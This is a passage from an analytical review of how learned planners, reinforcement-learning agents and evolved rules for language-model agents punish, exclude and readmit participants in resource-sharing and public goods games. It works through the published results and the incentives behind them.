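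The planner then played 40-round games against these virtual players. It received each player's previous offer and return and the size of the pool, then divided the pool into five shares, one for each of the four players and one that stayed in the pool. Its reward was the group's total surplus. The network's design guaranteed that players received equal offers in the first round and that seat number did not affect how a player was treated. After 500,000 updates, the researchers took the saved version with the highest surplus in simulation and tested it on new people.

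This planner received previous offers as well as previous returns, so it could distinguish a player who kept all 50 units from one who was offered nothing, which the proportional rule cannot do. It could therefore learn to penalize a refusal and still readmit a player with nothing to give. It also remembered each player's whole history, but Koster and colleagues report that a version without this memory did almost as well.

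The virtual players are the weak point of any such pipeline. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these players can imitate people poorly outside the conditions they were trained on, and that they miss sudden shifts in how a whole group behaves. They also describe a paradox in which designing a good mechanism requires good models of people, but the data for those models should come from people living under that mechanism. The prototype games only partly addressed this, because the final planner could still make offers unlike any in the data.

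### What happened with paid players

The first experiment put 640 people from the UK and the US into 160 groups of four. Forty groups played under each of the three hand-written rules and forty under the planner. Players did not know that every game was set to last 40 rounds, and their bonus depended on their surplus up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to wait until the end to defect. They could see everyone's offers and returns but received no explanation of the rule. Under proportional sharing, a player could therefore learn of the penalty for returning zero only by incurring it or seeing someone else incur it.

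| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games with all four players still active | Approximate Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues write that 65 percent of the planner's games lasted and that 55 percent "of these" had all four players, but the 55 percent almost certainly refers to all 40 games. It is exactly 22 of 40, whereas 65 percent of 40 is 26, and no whole number of games is 55 percent of 26. On the literal reading, about 14 games, or 35 percent of the total, would have lasted with all four players, which is only slightly better than the mixed rule.

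The planner's groups earned a surplus about 150 percent greater than groups under proportional sharing, the best of the hand-written rules, and their Gini coefficient was also lower. Groups under the equal and mixed rules had even lower Gini coefficients, but most of their pools had collapsed.

The pool did not last reliably longer under the planner than under proportional sharing. On average, the planner kept more players drawing on it than the proportional or equal rule did, though not reliably more than the mixed rule. Measuring only whether the pool survived would have made the planner and the proportional rule look about the same, and hidden the fact that every proportional game had lost at least one player by the end.

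Among games that lasted, those with a higher surplus tended to be more unequal under the proportional rule (a correlation of 0.69 between surplus and inequality) but more equal under the planner (−0.5). Koster and colleagues call this striking because they did not train the planner to maximise equality. But it does not show that equality raised the surplus. When a group's members rarely defect, there is little reason for the planner to exclude anyone and the pool stays full, so low defection could explain both the equality and the high surplus.

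These results fell within the range simulated with virtual players on the measures that the researchers compared, which were surplus, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. The same simulations predict that games without a 40-round limit would last an average of 271 rounds under the planner, 105 under proportional sharing and 32 under equal sharing. These predictions are less reliable, because the standard deviation for the planner is 251 rounds and the virtual players were trained only on much shorter games.

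### Short exclusions followed by generous offers

Koster and colleagues found that the planner typically withheld offers from a defector for about one to five rounds and then made a more generous one. They compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games that punishes defection but sometimes forgives it. Exclusions were common under the planner, but on average much shorter than under any of the hand-written rules. The planner also divided the pool more equally as it filled.

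With the earlier numbers, exclusions of this length can be enough to deter defection. A player who defects keeps 50 units in one round instead of 14. If the planner then excludes it for three rounds and readmits it on the old terms, it has collected 50 units over four rounds, while a cooperator has collected 56. If the exclusion lasts only one or two rounds, the defector still comes out ahead, because a cooperator would have collected only 28 or 42 units. Exclusions that short would not deter a player who knew the rule and worked out the totals, although they may still work as a warning. A readmission offer above 50 units would lengthen the exclusion needed, because the defector could keep that too.

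Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups of people who excluded a member, varying how long the exclusion lasted and whether the group voted on its length. Longer exclusions increased cooperation more after the member returned, but only when the group had not chosen the length. Players under a planner do not choose the length either, so the planner's preference for short exclusions may owe more to what is lost by leaving a player out than to any advantage in discipline.

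According to the supplement to the preprint, the planner sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. A simpler rule that Koster and colleagues later derived from it did this less. These exclusions cannot have been an immediate response to a player returning nothing. They may have been delayed penalties, or the planner may have been concentrating a scarce resource on whoever returned the most. Either way, a player who received nothing just after giving generously would have difficulty working out what it had done wrong.

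The evidence that generosity coaxed people back is also open to question. Koster and colleagues related each offer to what the player returned in the same round and in the four rounds before and after it. Under the proportional rule, the offer depended on the previous return, as the formula requires. Under the planner, the offer was most strongly related to the return in the same round, which they interpret as players responding to the planner's offers. That is plausible, but some of the relation is automatic, because nobody can return more than they are offered. A cleaner test would randomly vary the size of the readmission offer and compare the fraction that players return.

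### Why total surplus can favour readmission

However many players there are, a group with a full pool can keep at most about 57 units a round indefinitely, because the other 143 have to go back. The planner earns the same reward whether four players keep 14.3 units each or one keeps 57 and the other three get nothing. The objective itself therefore doesn't favour readmission, so any advantage of readmitting players has to come from how people behave.

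In the preprint's simulations, the virtual players on average returned less than the pool needed when many of them were active, but more than it needed when only one was. Suppose a lone player with a full pool of 200 units returns 85 percent, keeping 30 units and returning 170. The 170 would grow to 238, but the pool holds only 200, so 38 are lost. If the planner offers 32 units to an excluded player and 168 to the loyal one, the pool still refills even if the readmitted player returns nothing. The surplus for the round rises from 30 units to 57. Readmission doesn't shrink the pool here because it uses growth that would otherwise be lost.

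When the pool is low, giving to someone who returns nothing slows its recovery considerably. Starting from 50 units, a lone player who returns 85 percent refills the pool in about eight rounds. If the planner gives half of the 50 to someone who keeps it all, refilling takes about twelve. The group gains 21 units of surplus in that round but reaches a full pool four rounds later, and each of those rounds could be worth up to 57 units. This would explain why a planner with no instruction to punish becomes harsher when resources are scarce. It also means exclusion is most likely when an excluded person has the least chance of finding resources elsewhere.

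The argument for readmission fails in several conditions that a designer can check for:

- **The remaining players already return about 71 percent.** No growth goes to waste, so the planner has nothing to gain from bringing anyone back and could leave a player out permanently at no cost to its score.
- **The pool has no effective maximum.** Every extra unit returned then goes on growing, and total surplus is highest if the most generous player gets nearly everything until close to the end.
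- **The game is about to end.** Units left in the pool at the end count for nothing, so a planner that can tell the end is near does best by paying whoever will keep the most. A readmission in the last few rounds may only be a way of emptying the pool.

Koster and colleagues simulated some changes of this kind. When they raised the pool's maximum size or growth factor, the planner produced more surplus and less inequality, even though it had trained on only one value of each. When they lowered them, the planner's results worsened about as much as those of the other rules. All of these pools still had a maximum, so the simulations do not cover the second condition. In another simulation, they added a penalty for inequality to a later planner's reward, and surplus fell as the penalty grew. Maximising surplus therefore favours some readmission but leaves considerable inequality.

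### Finding exclusion in any allocation rule

A designer can look for exclusion without understanding the network that produces it. They need a record, for each player and round, of the offer, the player's previous offer and return, and the size of the pool.

Searching those records for offers of exactly zero would miss most exclusions, because the last step of Koster and colleagues' planner, a softmax function, produces shares that are always at least slightly above zero. They therefore counted an exclusion whenever the offer to a player fell below 1 unit after an offer of 1 or more. In their game, 1 unit was the smallest offer from which a player could return anything. Elsewhere, the threshold should be the smallest amount that lets a participant take part, which may be well above zero.

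The next step is to plot how long each exclusion lasted against the round in which it began. If the player never came back, the starting round and the duration add up to the length of the game, so all permanent exclusions lie on one diagonal line. The main patterns are easy to recognise:

| Pattern in the plot | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Single points on the diagonal while the pool is healthy | The rule excludes individuals permanently, as proportional sharing does |
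| Four points on the diagonal in the same round, with the pool near zero | The resource collapsed, as under equal sharing |
| Many points near the bottom, spread over the whole game | The rule excludes players briefly and readmits them, as the learned planner did |
| Short exclusions only in the last rounds | Unclear, because the game ended before anyone could have been out for long |

The last row can distort averages, because an exclusion that begins three rounds before the end can't last longer than three rounds, however harsh the rule. Averages should therefore leave out late exclusions or come from longer games. The plot can also make repeated exclusion look mild. It shows a player who is out for three rounds in every four as a series of short exclusions, but adding up the missed rounds shows that the player misses three-quarters of the game.

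Comparing each exclusion with the player's previous return shows whether the rule is responding to defection. The rule is doing something other than punishing free riders if many exclusions follow generous returns, as some of the planner's did. The previous offer helps distinguish a player who refused to give from one who had nothing to give.

A pool is usually low because people have been defecting, so records alone cannot show whether the planner makes unequal offers in response to scarcity, to the defections or to both. Koster and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity by giving the planner a false pool size in games with virtual players. They multiplied the true size by factors from 0.1 to 6 and measured the Gini coefficient of the planner's average offers. Scarcity alone was enough to make the planner harsher. When the reported size was a tenth of the true size, the planner divided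 the pool about as unequally as the proportional rule. When the reported size was inflated, its offers became more equal.

Anyone repeating this test should change the pool size everywhere it enters the rule, since a planner may receive it through more than one input. Results for the largest factors need caution. Six times a full pool is 1,200 units, which could never have occurred in training, and the planner's response to impossible values is weak evidence of how it behaves in real games. Recording which players' offers fall below the participation threshold would also help, because the Gini coefficient alone can't distinguish a rule that gives everyone something from one that shuts out a single player.

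The method works on other rules and other inputs, as long as the designer can query the trained rule. Oin and colleagues applied it to their network planner by changing how much one agent appeared to own, without changing the agents' contributions or the pool. This markedly increased or decreased the inequality in how the planner divided the pool. The equal and proportional formulas gave the same shares as before because they do not use that information.

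## How agents learn to punish and shut out one another without a planner

When agents punish and exclude one another directly, a designer has no single rule to inspect. Each agent has learned only what raises its own reward, and together they may shut out free riders, weak participants or whoever is nearby.

### Harvesters with a time-out beam

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this early with a game in which agents move around a grid collecting apples. An apple regrows only if others remain within two squares of it. The chance of regrowth per step is 10 percent with more than four apples nearby, but 1 percent with only one or two. If agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

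Agents can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's points, but the target loses harvesting time and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward.

Training went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents quickly learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the grid, in one recorded game by about step 500. At the low point, they collected less than half of what they had at the start of training, when they were moving at random. Harvests began to recover after about 1,500 games, once agents had discovered that removing a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. They kept using the beam as apples became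 more plentiful, and the group's harvest rose slightly above its original level.

The apples recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time, which did not require any agent to learn restraint. Each hit from the beam stops its target from harvesting for 2.5 percent of a game, so if every agent in a group of twelve took ten hits, an average of nine would be harvesting at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the game.

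This kind of exclusion sustained the resource without enforcing any standard of behaviour. A shooter could gain by removing any competitor for the apples, whether that agent left some to regrow or stripped the patch.

An individual agent's reward reveals little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the group's outcome:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
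|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward the group collects per step | Twelve agents that each collect 100 points in 1,000 steps score 1.2 |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient | A Gini coefficient of 0.375 gives 0.625 |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect their rewards | A steady harvest scores about 500, or about 250 if it stops halfway |
| Peace | Average number of agents in play at each step | Twelve agents that each miss a quarter of the game score 9 |

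During the recovery, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. Anyone watching only the first two would have thought the agents had learned to cooperate. The peace score shows how much exclusion there is, but not how it is spread among the agents. It is 9 whether all twelve agents miss a quarter of the game or three of them miss all of it.

### Territories and too much punishment

Perolat and colleagues next gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small area, where it harvested without exhausting the apples. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map and earned less. An agent that controls an area benefits from restraint, as does a player left alone in Koster and colleagues' pool.

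When all the agents had the beam, Perolat and colleagues found that the shape of the map affected how unequal their rewards became. Inequality was greatest on maps divided into walled regions with a single entrance each, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage. The excluded agents were therefore those that learned late, however carefully they harvested.

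Perolat and colleagues mixed trained agents that used the beam with trained agents that did not, in varying proportions. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, however many of the others used it. The equilibrium was therefore for every agent to use it, since none could gain by changing its behaviour alone. But the average reward was highest when seven agents did not use it.

The beam benefited its user, so the group got too much punishment rather than too little, the reverse of the second-order dilemma. Agents that did not fire also had little protection. Once there were more than five of them, each further agent that gave up the beam made the remaining shooters better off and the other non-shooters worse off.

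### Learning to cut off defectors

For exclusion to work as a sanction, agents must learn whom to exclude. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) studied this in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using two agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned 0. A defector facing a cooperator earned 2, and the cooperator lost 1. The agents played only if both chose to link, and otherwise earned 0. Each agent had one neural network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for deciding whether to link.

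Agents that had to learn from scratch both whether to cooperate and whether to cut a link never established cooperation, even if they could cut the link every round. This is probably because a defector linked to another defector earns 0, the same as it would earn alone, so it has no reason to cut the link. Only an agent that cooperates loses by staying linked to a defector and can learn from that loss.

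Ueshima and colleagues then made one agent cooperate in every round but let it learn when to link. When it could cut the link every round, it learned to seek a link 63.4 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 39.9 percent of the time after its partner defected. Mutual cooperation dipped after about 100,000 games and then recovered. Mutual cooperation collapsed if the agents could cut the link only every other round, or not at all.

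The researchers programmed one agent to seek a link only after its partner had cooperated, but let it learn whether to cooperate itself. Both agents soon defected, which left no cooperation for the linking rule to preserve. Ostracism is therefore unlikely to start cooperation in a group that has none, although it can help cooperators survive.

A milder response, copying the partner's last move, worked more reliably. When one agent did this, most runs reached mutual cooperation even without any way to cut the link. The learned ostracism was also imprecise. After its partner cooperated, the permanent cooperator still refused it more than a third of the time. If the partner would have cooperated again, each refusal left both agents one point worse off.

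### Choosing among many partners

With only two agents, cutting the link leaves both alone. In a larger group, an agent can drop one partner and look for a better one. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when this leads learning agents to cooperate. Their agents keep a partner if both cooperated and otherwise draw a new one at random. A partner's cooperation is worth b, and an agent saves c by defecting. In a game of two rounds, learning moves the agents toward cooperation if

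b × V > 2c

where V is the variance of the agents' cooperation rates. The left side is the expected gain from having a more cooperative partner in the second round, and the right side is the cost of cooperating in both rounds.

If all agents cooperate at the same rate, V is 0, and cooperating cannot bring an agent a better partner. If half of them cooperate 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent, V is 0.16, and b must be more than 12.5 times c. V cannot exceed 0.25, so under the formula b must always be more than 8 times c, although Russell and colleagues give only the weaker bound of 4. The required ratio of b to c is lower in longer games. Russell and colleagues also prove that the population ends up defecting if agents always keep their partners or always switch, because neither rule gives cooperators better partners than defectors.

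They describe dropping defectors as a weak form of ostracism, and their model supports this. In a group where half the agents cooperate 90 percent of the time and half cooperate 10 percent of the time, an agent that never cooperates gets a new partner every round, and its partners cooperate 50 percent of the time. An agent that always cooperates keeps good partners for longer, so in a long game its partners cooperate about 82 percent of the time. An agent unable to cooperate therefore loses access to the best partners, but it never has to sit out a round.

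Agents can also learn for themselves which partners to choose. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents to pick partners using a record of each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. Mutual cooperation became common, and agents did not choose partners that mainly exploited others. The exploiters could still pick partners themselves, so they kept playing, but in fewer games.

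Longer records delayed cooperation because exploiters used them to find tolerant victims and avoid agents that would retaliate. An agent that retaliates against defectors has defections on its own record, while one that tolerates exploitation has a clean record. Any rule that counts defections without recording what provoked them has the same problem, because it treats a punisher like a free rider.

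When the record held only one move, telling agents who their opponent was also reduced mutual cooperation, to below 30 percent of interactions, and agents mostly chose the same few partners. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn only how to treat its chosen victim, while a popular cooperator must learn to retaliate against many different defectors. With records of 5 or 10 moves, mutual cooperation was above 50 percent even when agents knew who their opponent was.

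### Reputation and appearance

Identity had the opposite effect in a game where it came with a record of everyone's contributions. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had 120 people play in groups of five. Players collected apples from an orchard that stopped producing if nobody cleaned a nearby river. They cleaned much more, and earned more, when they could tell one another apart and see how much each had recently cleaned. Learning agents showed the same pattern, but only because Hughes and colleagues had built a concern for reputation into their reward:

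r_rep = −α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own cleaning and c̄ is the group average. Typical values are 2.7 for α and 0.18 for β, so the penalty for falling short of the average is about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount. If four agents clean 10 units each and a fifth cleans 5, the average is 9. The fifth agent loses 10.8, and each of the others loses 0.18.

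Cleaning takes skill as well as time, because a player has to move to the river and aim. The formula measures only the amount cleaned, so a clumsy agent that spends as long at the river as everyone else is still penalized. In this model, the penalty only changes what the agent learns and doesn't exclude it. But if agents chose partners by the same measure, clumsy agents would be among the first left out.

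Agents can also shut out others because of how they look. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues trained agents to choose rowing partners in a game where each boat needs two rowers. Every player was purple or teal. The researchers varied how closely colour matched rowing behaviour in training, then tested the agents with new partners whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

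Agents from strongly biased training groups continued to choose by colour. The researchers scored this with an index that is positive when partner choices follow colour more than behaviour. Choosing only by colour scores about 28 to 48, and choosing at random scores between −10 and 10. These averages cover every level of training bias, including none:

| Agent has memory | Races per game | Index in first race | Index in last race |
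|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Memory and repeated meetings reduced discrimination, as expected if agents were learning from experience with individual partners. But no type of agent reliably ignored colour, even after eight races, enough to try all five other players. If participants who can contribute little share a visible trait, agents may therefore learn to avoid everyone with that trait, including those who could contribute fully.

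Researchers usually decide what counts towards a good reputation, but agents can learn that too. Ren, Li and Yao (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents assign reputations to their neighbours without a preset norm, and found that cooperation increased and agents with similar strategies formed clusters. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to judge reputations and act on them using only the game's rewards, and found that norms emerged together with cooperation. Before relying on a learned standard, a designer would need to test how agents rate a participant that gives all it can but has little to give.

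### Paying agents to punish

Punishing another agent usually reduces the punisher's own reward, whereas choosing partners reduces it little. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested whether a good reputation would make up for the punisher's loss. Agents in groups of five gained reputation by punishing defectors and lost it by punishing cooperators, and they could use reputations to choose partners. When agents lost 3 points overall for punishing a defector, they failed to learn to punish and cooperation did not develop. When they gained 2 points overall, every version of the group learned to cooperate.

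The payment did not prevent mistakes. At first, agents that could punish only their own partners often punished cooperators. They began to target defectors after about 140 of the 2,000 training episodes, and cooperation rose rapidly at around episode 350. Groups cooperated more when bystanders could punish, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because they had twice as many opportunities to make mistakes that reduced their earnings.

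In these simulations, the researchers' software classified agents as defectors and assigned rewards accordingly. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (May 2026), Tang, Kong and colleagues show what can happen when agents are instead rewarded for punishments based on their own consensus. They tested one such method, CNM, in a game where two agents collect coins. Either agent gains a point from any coin, but if it takes one of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The CNM agents came to punish every action, because punishing itself earned rewards, and neither learned to collect coins. A second method that rewards punishment, LPOLA, did worse in several games than ordinary learning agents that could punish but earned nothing extra for it.

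### Punishing whatever lowers the punisher's reward

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, pays nothing for punishing. Each agent first trains a separate network to identify which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The network takes in what the agent observes and what the remaining agents are doing, then assigns a probability to each action the other agent could take. Training maximises the average of

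−r + βH

where r is the punisher's own reward, H measures how evenly the network spreads the probabilities, and β sets the weight of that second term. The first term shifts probability toward harmful actions, and the second keeps the network from settling on a single action too early. An action counts as defection if its probability is above 1/k, where k is the number of possible actions. After this training, the network stays fixed while the agents learn how to play.

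The network assigns each action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions and determines the fine. The action with the highest probability brings the full fine, and any other defection brings a fraction equal to its probability divided by the highest one. In a public goods game where players could give 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, these fractions were 1, 0.79, 0.70 and 0. An agent that gives 0.2 because it has nothing more to give still pays 70 percent of the full fine.

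The punisher is more likely to impose the fine when past punishment has worked. It divides play into windows of equal length and calculates the share of windows in which punishment failed to reduce the target's defections. Its chance of punishing the next defection is 1 minus that share.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in a public goods game and four games set on a grid, where it outperformed the alternatives overall. When they replaced the trained network with an untrained one, the group's reward in the coin game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. Fixing the chance of punishment at 100 percent made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. Adjusting that chance mattered only against opponents that did not respond to punishment.

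Labelling harmful actions as defection works well in a public goods game, where withholding a contribution lowers everyone else's reward. It is riskier for a common pool such as Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where every apple a neighbour picks leaves one fewer for the punisher, even if the neighbour harvests sustainably. A network trained this way might learn to label ordinary use as defection. Tang and colleagues did not test the method in that orchard.

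For the public goods game, they derive how large the fine must be. With n agents, an endowment e, a multiplier m and a fine δ from each of the others, contributing pays if

e·m/n − e + (n − 1)δ > 0

With five agents, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, an agent that contributes its coin gets back 0.6 and avoids four fines. Contributing is therefore better than keeping the coin if 0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, where δ is the size of each fine, so the fine must be above 0.1. In simulations, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when punishing cost as much as 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

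### An agent that cannot contribute

Tang and colleagues set the fine at 0.7 in their main public goods experiment. They did not include an agent that was unable to contribute, but its payoff follows from their derivation. If the other four agents contribute, it receives 4 × 3/5 = 2.4 from the fund. If all four also punish it, it loses 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. It then ends each round 0.4 worse off than if it had stayed out of the game, and it cannot prevent this by changing its behaviour.

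The fine could be much lower and still deter free riders, since 0.3 was enough for full cooperation in the simulations. At that level, an agent that cannot contribute would keep 1.2 of its 2.4, and it would break even at 0.6. Any fine between 0.3 and 0.6 would therefore have sustained cooperation without making participation a loss for such an agent.

The method's own adjustment would also relieve the agent over time. Because its defection rate never falls, each new window counts as a failure of punishment. Tang and colleagues treat the first two windows as successes by default, so the chance of punishment stays at 100 percent through the third window and then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on:

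| Window | Chance of each fine | Expected fines per round | Expected gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 100% | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Fourth | 50% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fifth | 33% | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| Tenth | 12.5% | 0.35 | 2.05 |

The agent would recover its early losses during the fifth window. This trend is in the same direction as in Tang and colleagues' tests, where punishment of an agent programmed to always defect declined over time. The recovery would come too late for a participant that could not absorb the losses of the first three windows.

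The fines would also fade for a stubborn free rider, because the method responds only to whether punishment changes behaviour. If the free rider contributed along with the other four agents, it would gain 2 a round after subtracting its own coin. But if it had ignored every fine, from the tenth window on it would gain slightly more by continuing to refuse. The learning opponents in Tang and colleagues' tests moved toward cooperation instead, but an agent that planned far enough ahead could wait for the fines to fade.

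An agent whose capacity to contribute varies could do worse than one that can never contribute. Whenever it manages to give more, its defection rate falls, and the punisher counts this as evidence that punishment works. If half of its windows show a clear fall, its chance of being punished stays near 50 percent. Its higher contributions at some times would therefore lead to continued punishment when it can give less.

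Agents could limit these losses if they were able to leave. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of public goods games in which agents can opt out as "loners". This option lowered the multiplier needed for cooperation and kept defectors from spreading. In Tang and colleagues' game, an agent unable to contribute would have reason to leave during the first three windows, when it would lose 0.4 a round by staying. Its departure would look voluntary, so a designer who counted only the agents that others had shut out would miss it.

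## Punishment in rules written for, and enforced by, language-model agents

Unlike the agents in the grid and coin games, language-model agents can follow written rules, and a computer search can write those rules. The resulting rules may still be harsh on a participant who has little to contribute.

### How a search writes rules

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolved a set of rules, which they call a constitution, for six agents on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents had to collect wood for a shelter, and the other three had to collect stone and gems for a market. Agents could see only the squares around them. They could gather, deposit, give away or steal resources, send messages, and attack one another. A successful attack eliminated its target.

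The search changed only the text of the rules, never the agents' language model. It repeated four steps:

1. Pick an existing constitution, usually one with a high score.
2. Show it to a language model along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new version through two simulations of 40 turns each and average the scores.
4. Keep it if it beats the most similar constitution already stored, or if nothing similar is stored yet.

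Three populations of constitutions evolved side by side for 30 iterations, and every five iterations the best fifth of each moved to the next population. This helped because a single population could get stuck. One run with a single population ended with agents that spent 65 percent of their actions on messages and gifts, and it never scored above 0.255. The two runs with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530.

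The search maximised what Kumar and colleagues call the stability score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the fraction of agents still alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Kumar and colleagues ran the best evolved constitution and three others ten times each:

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Stability score |
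|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and look after yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution had seven rules in order of priority, and the first was to deposit any needed resource immediately. Messages and gifts made up 0.9 percent of actions, compared with 62.2 percent under "helpful, harmless and honest". Claude's prompt described the game but not the formula for the score, so the comparison with Claude is less even than it looks. The productivity figure is also hard to reconcile with the published description. The agents have 180 turns between them and gather one unit per turn, so they could not have completed 91 percent of projects that require 300 units.

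None of the constitution's seven rules punishes an agent for contributing too little, and the harshest sanction in the simulation was not among them. The last rule forbids attacks and thefts except against an agent that has attacked in the same turn.

### Removal by rank

Every 10 turns, a part of the simulation called the Overseer permanently removed the agent that had deposited the least so far. Kumar and colleagues built this in to create pressure to survive, and the search could not change it. Four of the six agents were gone by turn 40 under any set of rules, so the removals are not evidence that evolution favours exclusion.

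They also cap survival at 2/6, so the survival term adds at most 0.1 and the total score cannot exceed 0.6. Kumar and colleagues justify the term as protection for the worst-off, but three of the four constitutions received the same 0.1 from it. Killings among agents could lower that amount, but saving an agent from removal could never raise it.

The problem is more obvious in a longer version of the game. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) ran the grid for 80 turns in *Internal vs. External*, with removals every 10 turns, so no agent could last beyond turn 60. The evolved rules still averaged 0.458 because the agents had nearly finished the projects before they were all removed.

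Removal by rank also punishes the weakest participant even when everyone is doing their best. Suppose six agents work as fast as they can and deposit 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 and 15 units every 10 turns. The Overseer removes the slowest at turn 10, the next slowest at turn 20, and so on, until only the two fastest remain. Even if all six could double their output, it would remove the same four in the same order. Under a fixed minimum of 14 units per 10 turns, it would remove none of them.

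Ranking can also let a free rider escape punishment. If the fastest agent reduced its effort and deposited 16 units instead of 20, it would still outrank the slowest agent, which deposits 15 at full effort. An agent can even protect itself by sabotaging a rival, since lowering the rival's total improves the agent's rank as much as raising its own total would.

An agent's position also matters because gems are scarcer than wood. At the start, there are four to six wood squares with three to seven units each, but only two or three gem squares with one to three units each. An agent that collects gems because its team needs them has less to deposit, but the Overseer compares it with the wood gatherers. One of the evolved rules was to stay above the teammate who had deposited least, which not every agent can do.

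### Evolved punishment and voted penalties

Niranjani and colleagues compared rules written by a search with rules the agents wrote for themselves. They tested each method ten times in each of three settings: the grid, a trading game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and the multiplier on contributions was 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens a round on punishing others, and each token spent cost the target 3 tokens.

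The Overseer was also present here, but it used a different standard. The main text describes it as eliminating the lowest contributor, while the game instructions in the appendix have it eliminate the player with the least accumulated wealth. In a public goods game, these two rules can target opposite players. If one agent keeps its 10 tokens while the other five give theirs, the free rider earns 22.5 that round and each giver earns 12.5, so removing the poorest player removes a giver.

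The search produced three rules for this game. The first was to contribute 10 tokens every round, and the third was to announce that intention to the others. The second required an agent to spend one token punishing each player it noticed had "contributed less than 10 in the preceding round", but never to spend more than one token on punishment in a round, which is impossible if two players fall short.

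In the other version, agents started with no rules. Every 10 turns, each agent could propose up to two rule changes, and a change passed if more agents voted for it than against it. Across 30 runs, agents never proposed that anyone should pay to punish another. In 29 runs, they adopted administrative penalties, such as a 5 percent deduction for giving less than a minimum. The simulation did not carry out these deductions, so agents read the rule and decided whether to comply.

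Other voted rules protected weak participants, although these protections, like the penalties, were not put into effect. In one public goods run, agents adopted an emergency payment for any player whose wealth fell below 20 percent of the average. One grid constitution included exemptions from the minimum contribution, help from a stronger agent and a guaranteed 5 percent share of the communal resources.

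Niranjani and colleagues say the difference arises because a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members. That may be true, but the instructions also differed. The model that wrote the evolved rules received a description of free riding, the punishment action and the scoring formula. The system prompt for evaluating those rules also asked whether they helped resist free riding and used punishment strategically. The instructions for proposing changes mentioned none of this, although the agents did read about punishment while playing. Also, only ten of the 30 voting runs used the public goods game, the one game with an explicit punishment action.

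### What the scores show

The evolved rules scored highest in all three games, although the differences in the trading game were too small to be reliable. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier in the public goods game without changing the evolved rules:

| Game | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
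| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

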